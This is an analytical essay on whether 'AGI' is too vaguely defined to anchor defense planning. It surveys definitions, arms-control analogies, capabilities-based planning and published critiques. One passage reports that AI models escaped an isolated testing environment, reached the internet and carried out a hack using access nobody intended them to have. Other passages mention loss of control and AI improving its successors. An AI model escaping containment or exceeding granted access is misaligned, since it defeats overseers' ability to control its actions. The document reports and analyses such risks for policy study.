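# The critique that AGI is too ill-defined to anchor national security planning

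## What AGI means and what defense planners need from a term

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed humans at most or all cognitive tasks. The term distinguishes it from AI that does one job, such as playing chess or recognizing faces. Several AI companies say their purpose is to build AGI, and in recent years legislators, strategists and military writers have begun to treat its arrival as something to plan for.

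Some defense scholars and policy researchers argue that AGI does not refer to an event that a government could observe, test for or act on. They think planners would do better to track particular abilities of AI systems, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Defenders of the term reply that tracking separate abilities would miss what a general system would change. Taking a side does not require a view on when AGI will arrive, because the dispute is about what planners need from the term. It therefore starts with what people have meant by AGI.

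### Definitions from 1997 to 2026

The term AGI began in writing about war, with Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). The paper is mostly about machines that could assemble weapons atom by atom and let rival states multiply their arsenals within days. Gubrud added AI as a separate route to the same instability. He defined AGI as systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an airplane, analyzing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

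Gubrud cared about AGI because it could speed up weapons production. In his account, people limit the pace of production because they tire, make mistakes and take twenty years to educate. Software that replaced them could be copied as fast as factories built computers. He also wrote that AI systems would probably develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". So Gubrud, who first used the term, seems not to have expected a visible moment when machines matched people.

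The phrase then entered computer science by a separate route. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, reports that Shane Legg coined it again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. It also quotes Gubrud's definition, but without the words "industrial or military". *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, summarizes Legg and Goertzel's idea of AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. It notes that this wording leaves open which tasks and which people.

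Later definitions closed those gaps in different ways. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans", which specifies no tasks. Morris and colleagues proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. One level, "Competent AGI", requires performance at least as good as the median skilled adult's on most cognitive tasks. *AGI*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects lasting months.

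In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, rejects counting what a system can do. He argues that developers can produce skill at any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill shows little about a machine's intelligence. A person needs a general ability to learn in order to play chess well, but a chess program does not. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs his benchmarks, builds on this in its *ARC-AGI Series*, defining AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

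Military writers have not settled on any of these definitions. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain. Most other authors reserve the term superintelligence for something beyond AGI. Yet Zweibelson also sets a far lower bar, writing that humanity will "quickly enter into AGI territory" once an AI system produces a doctoral dissertation that can compete with human ones.

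| Source | Tasks covered | Standard | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Any industrial or military operation that needs a human mind | Rivals or surpasses the human brain | Doing the work |
| OpenAI charter | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms humans | Doing the work, with high autonomy |
| ARC Prize | Problems the developers did not anticipate | Matches humans | Learning new skills |
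| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Most cognitive tasks | At least the median skilled adult | Being able to do the tasks, among them learning |
| METR | Vast majority of non-physical work | Expert | Doing the work, over months |
| Zweibelson | All relevant or useful domains | Greatly exceeds humans | Superior intellect in general |

The choice between "most" and "all" affects which systems count as AGI. One sample definition in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills. Under a rule like that, a system with a poor long-term memory would not be AGI even if it could outperform every professional at breaking into networks. Requiring only "most" avoids this problem, but then somebody has to count tasks, and tasks have no natural unit. Intelligence analysis could be one task or forty. Morris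 and colleagues sort systems only into narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to this and want five degrees of generality instead of two.

Whether a system matches or exceeds humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so they would judge its English prose against fluent writers of English. They also place other people's definitions on their scale. The claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI is at the lowest AI level, "Emerging". OpenAI's charter definition fits best at "Exceptional", three levels higher. Zweibelson's definition would have to be at the top of the scale or above it.

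The distinction between performing tasks and learning new ones has the most direct military relevance. An attack that takes down a hospital's network does the same harm whether the attacking software learned its skill efficiently or needed far more data to acquire it. Chollet grants that task performance is the right measure when completing the specified task is the only goal. But war is full of situations that nobody specified, and in those a system's ability to handle the unfamiliar would be a better guide for planners than its score on known tasks. Critics of AI could long argue that systems lacked this ability, but that argument is now weaker. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model, released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments.

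Definitions of AGI measure different things, so the same machine can qualify under one and not another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim satisfied only a performance-based family. It did not satisfy three others, and it could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labor. The exact tally deserves little weight, because Aguilera Briones chose and scored the sources alone, and they dated from 2024 and 2025. However the sources are scored, definitions that measure different things can still produce different results, and some may be met years before others.

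Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts a public exchange from September 2026 in which Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" in reference to GPT-6 Astra. Hours later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Neither post would have helped a defense ministry decide what to do.

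### Operational definitions

An operational definition states the observation or test that decides whether a term applies. Arms control is a good example because adversaries have to use the same words. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead or more fuel, so the two sides could have disputed its range if the treaty had not defined the term. For a new type of ballistic missile, range meant the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. For a new cruise missile, it meant the distance the missile could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel.

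The treaty still collapsed in a dispute over compliance. The United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, well beyond 500 kilometers. In January 2019 Russia put the missile on display and said its maximum range was 480 kilometers. The United States withdrew that August. But the two governments agreed on what an intermediate-range missile was and disputed only how far this one could fly, and flight tests leave evidence of range that intelligence agencies can collect. The precise definition also had a drawback, since the ban did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which could reach the same targets.

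No definition in the table above is operational in this sense, though some come closer than others. "Competent AGI" specifies a percentile and a reference population but no task list, and Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can classify systems unambiguously until a standard set of tasks exists. More than two years later, Burnell and colleagues, several of them from the same group, still described the field as lacking a clear framework for measuring progress. ARC Prize (2025) offers a working test of a kind, in which AGI has arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. The result therefore depends on how hard people have looked for such tasks. Researchers have since tried to give AGI a score, with mixed results.

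### Planning without a named enemy

Defense departments have faced a similar problem in defining future adversaries. Gubrud's paper quotes Pentagon documents from the 1990s that warned of "global peer competitors" between 2005 and 2025 without naming any. At the time, the department sized its forces mainly to fight two nearly simultaneous regional wars, modeled on Iraq and North Korea. This gave planners a definite basis for their calculations, but it also tied the force to two enemies it might not end up fighting.

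In its Quadrennial Defense Review of September 2001, the Defense Department announced a change from this "threat-based" model to a "capabilities-based" one. Planners were to focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it would be or where war would break out. The standard definition of capabilities-based planning came the following year from Paul K. Davis of the research organization RAND, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*. He defined it as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within a budget that forces choices. The planner takes a mission, such as halting an invading army, and varies assumptions about the days of warning, the size of the attacking force, and whether allies open their bases. The planner can then see the conditions under which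 a proposed force succeeds or fails, which a single official scenario cannot show, however detailed it is.

The most serious criticism of capabilities-based planning was that it gives no obvious answer to how much spending is enough. A named enemy has a finite number of tanks, and a planner can work out how many weapons would stop them. "An adversary who might attack satellites" has no defined size, so each military service can present the program it already wanted as a needed capability. Davis had partly anticipated this problem by insisting that planners work within a budget. He also thought the contrast with threat-based planning was misleading, since nobody can judge a capability without some threat in mind. The 2018 National Defense Strategy again centered on named adversaries, China and Russia.

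People who want planners to track specific AI abilities take a similar approach. They propose to ask what someone could do with an AI system while leaving open whether that someone is a state, a criminal group or a runaway program, and whether the system counts as AGI. The same criticism applies, since a list of worrying abilities does not show which to fund first. The word "capability" can also mislead. In Pentagon usage it means the ability to achieve an effect under stated conditions and to a stated standard, which takes people, equipment and supply as well as technology. AI developers use it for what a model manages in a test. A model that finds flaws in software has a capability in the developers' sense, but a hostile state has one in the Pentagon's sense only when it can get that model's output into a power company's network on the day it chooses.

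### Three ways to use a term in a plan

How precise a term must be depends on how it is used. A planner may use AGI as a subject for contingency planning. Zweibelson's article opens with such an exercise. OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, China follows in 2027 by theft and reverse-engineering, Washington seizes the American systems, and in 2030 the two countries' AGIs destroy each other and most modern technology. Because the scenario stipulates that the announcement is true, planners can learn from it without a test for AGI. A staff officer can ask what legal authority would permit the seizure, or who would decide to hand a machine control of homeland defense.

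Scenario writers still have to say what the machine can do. If AGI means Morris and colleagues' median skilled adult, planners must prepare for a sudden abundance of competent clerks, programmers and analysts, some of them working for the other side. If it means Zweibelson's superintelligence, they must prepare for an opponent that humans cannot follow. An exercise built for one is poor preparation for the other, and two agencies that report having "planned for AGI" may have prepared for different things. Contingency planners can therefore use an untestable term as long as they describe the capabilities they mean by it.

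A term must meet stricter requirements when it is used as a trigger, which is a condition agreed in advance that sets off a stated action once it is met. The people who must act need to be able to tell that the condition has been met while there is still time for the action to help. If several parties made the agreement, they also need to reach the same verdict even when their interests differ. OpenAI's charter, for example, promises that the company will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It says a typical triggering condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the ...", and leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. This sets a numerical threshold, but there is no test for whether a project has succeeded, and the charter does not say who should estimate the probability. A company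 that wanted to keep competing could put the chance at 45 percent and conclude that the condition had not been met.

Changing what a trigger measures can make it precise. METR's overview mentions a definition of AGI as $100 billion in profits, which press reports attributed to Microsoft and OpenAI. An auditor can check that figure, and it may serve well enough for a contract about money. But it would be close to useless for security, because profits come after a system is in wide use. By the time an ability shows up in the accounts, it has been available to an intelligence service for some time. A company could also earn the profits from office software while a far more dangerous model sat unreleased. Morris and colleagues object to economic definitions in general for a related reason, which is that law and custom can hold back deployment of a system that is already able to do the work.

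A government or company may also make AGI the goal of a program. Its managers then need to know whether this year's system is closer to the goal than last year's, but the goal itself can stay somewhat vague. Chollet goes further and asks for quantitative definitions, arguing that clear goals and shared benchmarks have driven most of the field's progress. One of his examples is the prize that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered for a driverless vehicle that could cross a long stretch of desert. The best entrant covered less than eight miles in 2004, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course in 2005. DARPA could run this program without defining autonomous driving because it could judge vehicles by whether they finished a route and how fast.

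Chollet warns that people who optimize for one metric take shortcuts on everything it does not cover, and a vehicle that can cross a desert may drive badly in traffic. A vague goal, by contrast, is too easy to revise. OpenAI put AGI at the center of its 2018 charter, but heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from its chief executive, Sam Altman, that give AGI less prominence. A research organization can keep working after such a change. But if a treaty, statute or war plan had used AGI as its trigger, the officials bound by it would no longer know what should prompt them to act.

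## The published arguments against planning around AGI

Critics of AGI as a planning term make three claims, often in the same paragraph: the term has no agreed meaning, nobody could observe AGI arriving, and a government should watch something else even if AGI were perfectly defined. Each claim could be true while the others were false. Two governments might agree on exactly what AGI means and still be unable to tell whether a rival's laboratory had built it. Or everyone might see AGI arrive, but the damage might have been done by systems that came three years earlier. The claims also need different answers. A government can write a definition if one is missing, but that will not help if it is watching the wrong thing.

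### AGI has no agreed meaning

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the most careful version of this claim in a 2026 essay. Her argument rests on more than the variety of definitions. People have long disagreed about what AGI means, but she argues that this did little harm for much of that time and became a problem because of the way AI improved.

The exact definition of AGI would hardly matter if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human. A system that reached human level at one task would have reached it at nearly all the others too. Every definition would then be met at about the same time, whether it required AI to match people or exceed them, and whether it covered most tasks or all of them.

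AI progress has been jagged, meaning that the same system can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar. Toner infers that some definitions of AGI could be met long before others. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI reached human level in one of ten abilities each year from 2024 to 2033. A definition that requires most of the ten would be met in 2029, with the sixth ability, and a definition that requires all ten would be met in 2033. For the four years in between, people using different definitions could disagree about whether AGI exists, and each would be correct by their own definition.

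As evidence that this is already happening, Toner cites serious people who claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away. She concludes that people will not simply know AGI when they see it. The claims are good evidence for that conclusion but weaker evidence that jaggedness causes the disagreement. Two people who share a definition can also disagree because one overrates what the latest model can do, and some of the people who made these claims have a financial stake in the answer.

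Toner accepts that vague words such as "love" and "justice" can be useful because they still point a listener in the right direction. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single spot from far away but covers a wide area up close. In the early 2000s, when the best AI systems read zip codes, flagged credit card fraud or filtered spam, "general" intelligence was a helpful way to point at something very different. Today's systems are inside the cloud, since they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Toner thinks the term may have stopped being useful as early as November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was below human level at most things but clearly general in a way earlier systems were not.

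Toner's argument depends on how fast the abilities arrive as well as how unevenly. If the ten abilities in the example arrived two months apart instead of a year apart, the two definitions would be met within eight months of each other, and few planners would care about the difference. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects something close to this in his chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He agrees that AGI means too many things to too many people, and says his argument does not depend on the term. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks this would satisfy almost any reasonable definition, leaving robotics aside. If he is right, the choice of definition matters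 much less than Toner thinks. But a planner who relied on this answer would have to take a position on timing, the question people on all sides find hardest.

The collection also illustrates the confusion Toner describes. Its editors, from RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, let each contributor choose a definition. The political scientist Sarah Kreps puts full AGI fifteen to thirty years away, and she has in mind a system that could simulate an international crisis and show leaders how a blockade or a set of sanctions might play out. Brundage has in mind a cheaper and better substitute for people who work at computers. Their dates are for different systems, so it would make no sense to average them.

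The meaning of the term can shift even within one conversation. In 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, formerly the top AI adviser in the Biden White House. The published description of the episode, New York Times Opinion's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, defines AGI as a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task. In an excerpt, Klein instead speaks of perhaps the most transformative technology in human history, which is a claim about effects. Buchanan says that the administration was laying a foundation for "something that was coming" after it left office. An interview doesn't need the precision of a war plan, and that foundation might be useful under several definitions, but his successors could not have learned from the phrase what to prepare for.

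Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and security at Georgia Tech, draws a harsher conclusion in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He finds that definitions of AGI are "all over the map". He also argues that stories about AGI contain contradictions, and that contradictions can support any prediction. This last point is a standard result in logic. Anyone who accepts a statement P must also accept "P or Q", for any Q. If they also accept that P is false, they must accept Q.

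Lindsay applies this to Henry Kissinger's last book, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others. He quotes them as calling AI a future key determinant of world order and also a destabilizing force. They write that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence, and also that machines will kill with little uncertainty. These statements are in tension, but they don't strictly contradict each other. The passage about destabilization includes the condition "if unmanaged", so AI could produce order in one case and disorder in another. Lindsay's point from logic therefore does not apply, but a more modest complaint does. A planner who reads that AGI may bring either a total loss of human control or the unchecked rule of one victor has learned nothing about which to prepare for.

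Lindsay's own forecast has the same weakness as the writing he criticizes, because it depends on how AGI is defined. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, but by AGI he means a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. Someone who used the median-adult standard of Morris and colleagues could agree with him entirely about the technology and still give very different odds.

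Lindsay is more persuasive about who gains from a vague threat. In debates about cyber security, he writes, people exaggerated the threat of catastrophic warfare and paid too little attention to espionage, which is more common and less dramatic. AI firms, defense contractors and acquisition offices now have similar reasons to talk up the threat of a rival winning the race to superintelligence. Lindsay would rather have officials worry about problems that don't require a machine that matches humans at everything: commanders who expect too much of automation, states that blunder into long wars because they overestimated their AI, and officers who depend on AI so heavily that they stop reading and thinking for themselves.

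Toner suggests several replacements for the term. She thinks people use AGI for two purposes, and the first is to predict that life will change in kind once a certain system exists. She advises them to name that system and explain why it matters. Her candidates are:

- fully automated AI research, which could set off a rapid series of improvements;
- AI as adaptable as a human, which could cause job losses on a scale that people never recover from;
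- AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and could therefore dispense with them;
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

Other people use "AGI" only to say that AI still has a long way to go. She recommends they use "superintelligence" instead, which is just as vague but still distant enough for that purpose.

These replacements vary in how useful they would be to a planner. Human-level adaptability is close to Chollet's definition of AGI, and it raises the same questions about which humans to compare AI with and which test to use. There is no agreed test for consciousness. A warning that AI can run its own power stations and chip factories would come too late to be much use, as would the vivid milestones that Toner also likes, such as a civilization whose energy output grows tenfold every year. Automated AI research is the most promising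 candidate, because it would happen in a few companies and before the result that people fear. Toner intended her list to help people with different views understand each other, not to be a set of warning signs, and it serves its intended purpose well, since most of the items come with a stated consequence.

Her argument shows that any plan or law that uses the term "AGI" must define it. It does not show that the systems people worry about will never exist, or that a government could not choose one definition and apply it, as legislatures often do with contested words.

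### The arrival of AGI would not be an observable event

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that choosing a definition would not solve the problem. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they accept that there is no consensus on what AGI means but say this is beside the point, because if AGI were as momentous as people expect, its arrival would be obvious even without a definition.

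Narayanan and Kapoor compare AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. The bomb was observable, because nobody could doubt that it had exploded. It also had an immediate impact, since its use contributed to a quick end to the war and then changed relations between the great powers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither property. In their view, no particular level of ability has special significance, so an observer would have nothing to look for, and they see no reason for the world to change quickly once a system passes whatever level someone has chosen.

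To explain why nobody could observe AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of it by what they measure. Some definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, measure a system's impact on the world. Narayanan and Kapoor find this kind the most interesting but point out that it describes the world rather than the machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients. No laboratory test can determine whether a system will have that kind of impact, and the answer, like a company's profits, would come too late to serve as a warning.

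Other definitions concern a system's internal workings, such as whether it understands cause and effect. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they test behavior instead, and developers have repeatedly built systems that pass the test without having the internal quality. The most common definitions use benchmark scores, which invite the kind of shortcut Chollet warned about. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could meaningfully identify AGI only in retrospect.

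Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary, much more competent version of o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. This system would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess program and run it. It could find any web page it needed. But it could not learn from experience unless its developers retrained it, so a second user with the same unusual problem would have to give it the same help as the first. It would be AGI by several definitions, but they think it would probably still fail badly at many real tasks.

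They then make a stronger claim, that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. They give a separate reason for each effect that people expect:

- Economic change would be slow, because firms have to develop products, retrain workers and reorganize before they benefit from a new technology. With electricity and computing this took decades.
- No country would keep a decisive lead. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, and in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor put Chinese companies at most six to twelve months behind American ones.
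- Humans would not suddenly lose control, because a system's capability is different from its power. Capability is what it can do, while power depends on what people connect it to and permit.
- Superintelligence would not necessarily follow, since research has bottlenecks, such as collecting data from the real world, that faster programming does not remove.

A declaration of AGI would also be weak evidence that anything had happened. AI companies have promised AGI within a few years, and declaring it could help them protect their valuations, win customers and recruit staff. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to proposals for a government AGI project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Its managers would have no way to know when they had succeeded or how much more money they needed.

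Something can be hard to observe and still be important, however. If a hostile intelligence service learned to break a widely used code, it would matter a great deal, even though the victims might see no sign of it for years. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore cannot conclude that nobody should act without their reasons for expecting slow and limited effects. Those reasons are strongest for the economy. A port authority gets little from AI until it has changed its software, contracts and working practices, but someone who wants to stop the port's cranes needs only one capable model and a few operators. A lead of several months means little over decades of economic growth, but it could decide whether attackers or defenders find a flaw first. Narayanan and Kapoor state in a note that they do not analyze military AI, so it would be a mistake to treat their conclusion as advice to a defense ministry.

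Their distinction between capability and power also assumes that people can hold a system to the access they chose to give it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated testing environment, reached the internet and carried out a hack, using access that nobody meant them to have. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better containment was available and OpenAI should have used it, which would fit their view that safety depends on how people design the environment. But the distinction is less firm when a system can get around restrictions.

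Planners may also need to act on a declaration of AGI, even a false one, because other people believe it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state. Another contributor, James Fearon, doubts that AGI would ever let one country destroy another's nuclear forces in a single strike. Even if Fearon is right, a government that feared its rival was about to acquire this ability might attack first. If an American company declared AGI on the basis of a benchmark score, the Pentagon might learn nothing about the model from the announcement, but it would still have to consider how Beijing understood the claim and whether to offer reassurance.

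Kreps goes further and treats the lack of a visible arrival as the main danger. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", states cannot tell how capable their rivals are and tend to assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to repeated crises. She proposes moving through this period quickly, and openly enough for governments to follow one another's progress. But this only works if the period ends. If Toner is right that AGI is a cloud, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will recognize it only in retrospect, countries could race ahead for years and remain just as uncertain about their rivals. Kreps's list of things to observe, which includes published test results and the amount of computing a developer uses, is more durable because governments could track these without deciding whether a system was AGI.

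Narayanan and Kapoor, who are among the writers most skeptical of AGI as a milestone, allow one exception to their advice. They think AI systems that improve their own successors could have sudden effects, and they want governments to have early warning of this ability. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture it, since a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI.

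### AGI would be the wrong thing to watch

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist, and Lauren Kahn argue against the idea that the United States and China are in a race that the first country to build AGI will win outright. They argue that because researchers cannot agree on how to define AGI, nobody knows where the finish line is, which makes any policy of reaching it "inherently dubious".

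A vague definition of AGI doesn't by itself rule out planning around it, because a program with good intermediate tests can work without a precise goal, as DARPA's driverless-vehicle program did. Horowitz and Kahn have a better argument, which would hold even if everyone agreed on what AGI is. They think countries gain from a technology by adopting it, and that inventing it first matters much less. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but companies in many countries profited from cars, and Ford took an early lead through its production methods rather than its engines. They warn that the United States could build the world's most impressive models and still fall behind a country that made better use of ordinary ones. They note that China aims for widespread adoption of AI in specific industries by 2027.

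As part of their evidence, Horowitz and Kahn wrote that leading models still had shallow reasoning and generalized poorly to new problems. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar puzzles make that harder to maintain. But their argument about adoption does not depend on those weaknesses. A better model still has to get through procurement, security clearance and training before a logistics officer can use it, and they describe a government that is behind on computing hardware and on managing its own data. They do not tell officials to stop thinking about AGI, only to keep its pursuit from crowding out adoption. Schmidt, Kissinger's coauthor, has moved in the same direction. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes an article he wrote with Selina Xu arguing that people should stop obsessing over AGI.

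Adoption is a useful measure for a government that wants to know whether its own forces are keeping up. It is much less useful for judging threats from small groups, which can use a model without first reorganizing a bureaucracy. For those threats, critics of planning around AGI recommend tracking what AI systems can do.

The argument for this rests on the fact that some of the harms people associate with AGI do not require it. METR lists biological weapons, cyber offense, mass manipulation and loss of control among the severe risks of AGI, but notes that earlier systems could create the same risks to lesser degrees. The strength of the argument depends on how much smaller those earlier risks are. If a system well short of AGI can do most of the damage, a government that waits for AGI will prepare too late. If such a system can do only a little, AGI might be a reasonable thing to watch after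 all. Jaggedness makes the first possibility more likely, because one ability can become dangerous while the average is still low. But the answer could differ between biology and cyber offense, so each needs its own measurement.

Policy specialists discussed how to do this at the United States Capitol on September 18, 2025. The Federation of American Scientists organized the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and helped pay for the event. About 80 people came from government, industry, universities and research organizations such as RAND, and two members of Congress took part. Participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them, so the Federation's account of the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), gives no names or vote counts for particular views. Readers have to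 trust the Federation's judgment about which views were widely shared.

Participants broadly agreed that the risks do not depend on a single milestone. They also thought that one could learn little about strategic danger from the usual tests of AI, such as the entrance exam for American law schools. They wanted to know whether a system had crossed a threshold that made new kinds of military or economic action possible. They wanted to define AGI by capabilities and did not propose dropping the term. One speaker described AGI as the equivalent of millions of programmers, limited only by the available computing power. Another spoke of "deception machines" that would permanently confuse governments with false information. A third defined it as a system that can "automate the process of automation" by speeding up AI research.

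These definitions are more concrete than "human-level", but they describe different problems for different parts of a government, so describing AGI by its capabilities does not by itself produce agreement on what it is. Millions of programmers would concern economic and defense-industrial planners, while deception machines would concern the intelligence agencies. Somebody would need access to the companies that do AI research to notice that it was speeding up.

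After the meeting, the Federation suggested that agencies write operational definitions around thresholds and pair them with signposts showing when a system is getting close. Its examples are the ability to automate significant portions of research and development, to operate autonomously over long periods, and to contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. "Significant", "long" and "meaningfully" are vague in the same way as "most" in definitions of AGI, and the Federation does not put numbers on them. An agency could fix some of this fairly easily, for instance by stating the period of autonomous operation in hours. A meaningful contribution to a military decision would be much harder to measure, since even a staff officer's memo can make one.

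The participants' reasoning also supports the case for AGI as a planning term. Speakers identified reasoning ability as the source of the other capabilities they feared, including long-range planning and the improvement of future AI. They attributed the danger from biological weapons to a general acceleration of research, not to any specialized tool for biology. If one office watched biology and another watched cyber offense, and better reasoning raised both abilities at once, each office would see a change in its own field but might not realize that the other had seen one too. A planner who tracked general ability would be more likely to notice the common cause.

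But the same speakers also expected the new capabilities to appear unevenly and piecemeal. The two expectations are compatible if general reasoning improves steadily but each field has its own obstacles, such as laboratory skill in biology. In that case, a government would need to watch both the general trend and the particular fields, because neither would reliably predict the other. Evidence is needed to determine which pattern progress is following, whatever words are used to describe it.

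Commentators at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have taken both sides in this debate. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), published in The Center Square in July, praises the White House for leaving AGI out of its AI Action Plan and calls AGI an "arbitrary term" that is irrelevant to the main questions of national AI policy. The most direct reply to the critics is *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in The Dispatch in December. It concedes that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control it, but argues that this uncertainty "does not absolve policymakers" from considering the risks and taking precautions before it is too late.

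The December commentator accepts much of the critique, and even suggests that AI could go from AGI to superintelligence before people recognized what was happening. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the lack of an observable moment that there is nothing to respond to, while the commentator concludes that the response has to come first, because anyone who waits for a clear signal may not get one. Both rule out AGI as a trigger, but they disagree about whether a sudden and severe change is plausible, and in particular about whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own successors. If AI systems could do this, the commentator's case for early precaution is strong even without a definition of AGI.

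Precautions still have to address a specific danger. The commentator describes two dangers, a system that escapes human control and a rival that gains a permanent advantage by building AGI first. An official could plan for either one without settling what AGI means, but fear of losing control is a reason to slow development, while fear of a rival's lead is a reason to speed it up. An official told only to take precautions against AGI would not know which to do.

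Participants in the Federation's meeting tried to avoid this choice by looking for "no-regrets" measures, which would be worth taking whatever happened. They discussed giving the government its own ability to test AI models, running war games, setting up secure channels for companies to report incidents, and creating a coordinating office modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. All of these would help against a runaway system, a hostile state or a criminal group. More expensive measures, such as delaying the release of a model or moving a company's research into a guarded facility, would impose large costs if the agency ordering them was wrong. The agency would have to explain which ability justified the decision and how it knew that the model had that ability.

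## Three security strategies that rest on AGI

Three American proposals from the winter of 2024–25 set out quite different government responses to very capable AI. A congressional commission made AGI a program goal, wanting the United States to build it as fast as it could. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected countries to sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence, so their proposal needed a trigger. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND treated AGI as a subject for contingency planning and wanted officials to prepare for it without guessing when, or whether, it would arrive. A vague definition damages some of these plans much more than others.

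### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* makes 32 recommendations and identifies ten as the most important. The first of the ten is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

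They define AGI as being "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and add in the same sentence that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These standards differ. A system that did every kind of office work as well as a typical professional would arguably meet the first, but it would fail the second if the best mathematicians could still beat it. Because the second standard covers "every task", a single weakness would disqualify a system, as it would under other definitions that require all tasks.

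Even the definition's wording is uncertain. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, quoted it with "usurp" where the commission's executive summary has "surpass". Taken literally, "usurp" means that a machine takes people's place, which depends on employers as well as on the machine. The difference is probably a slip, but a program office would need to know which word applied.

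The original Manhattan Project had a much clearer goal. Mitre and Predd point out that when scientists in Germany split the atom in 1938, physicists elsewhere could see a technical path to a weapon. In April 1943, the physicist Robert Serber opened his introductory lectures for new staff at Los Alamos by stating the project's goal in one sentence, which was to make a practical military weapon, a bomb that released its energy through a fast neutron chain reaction.

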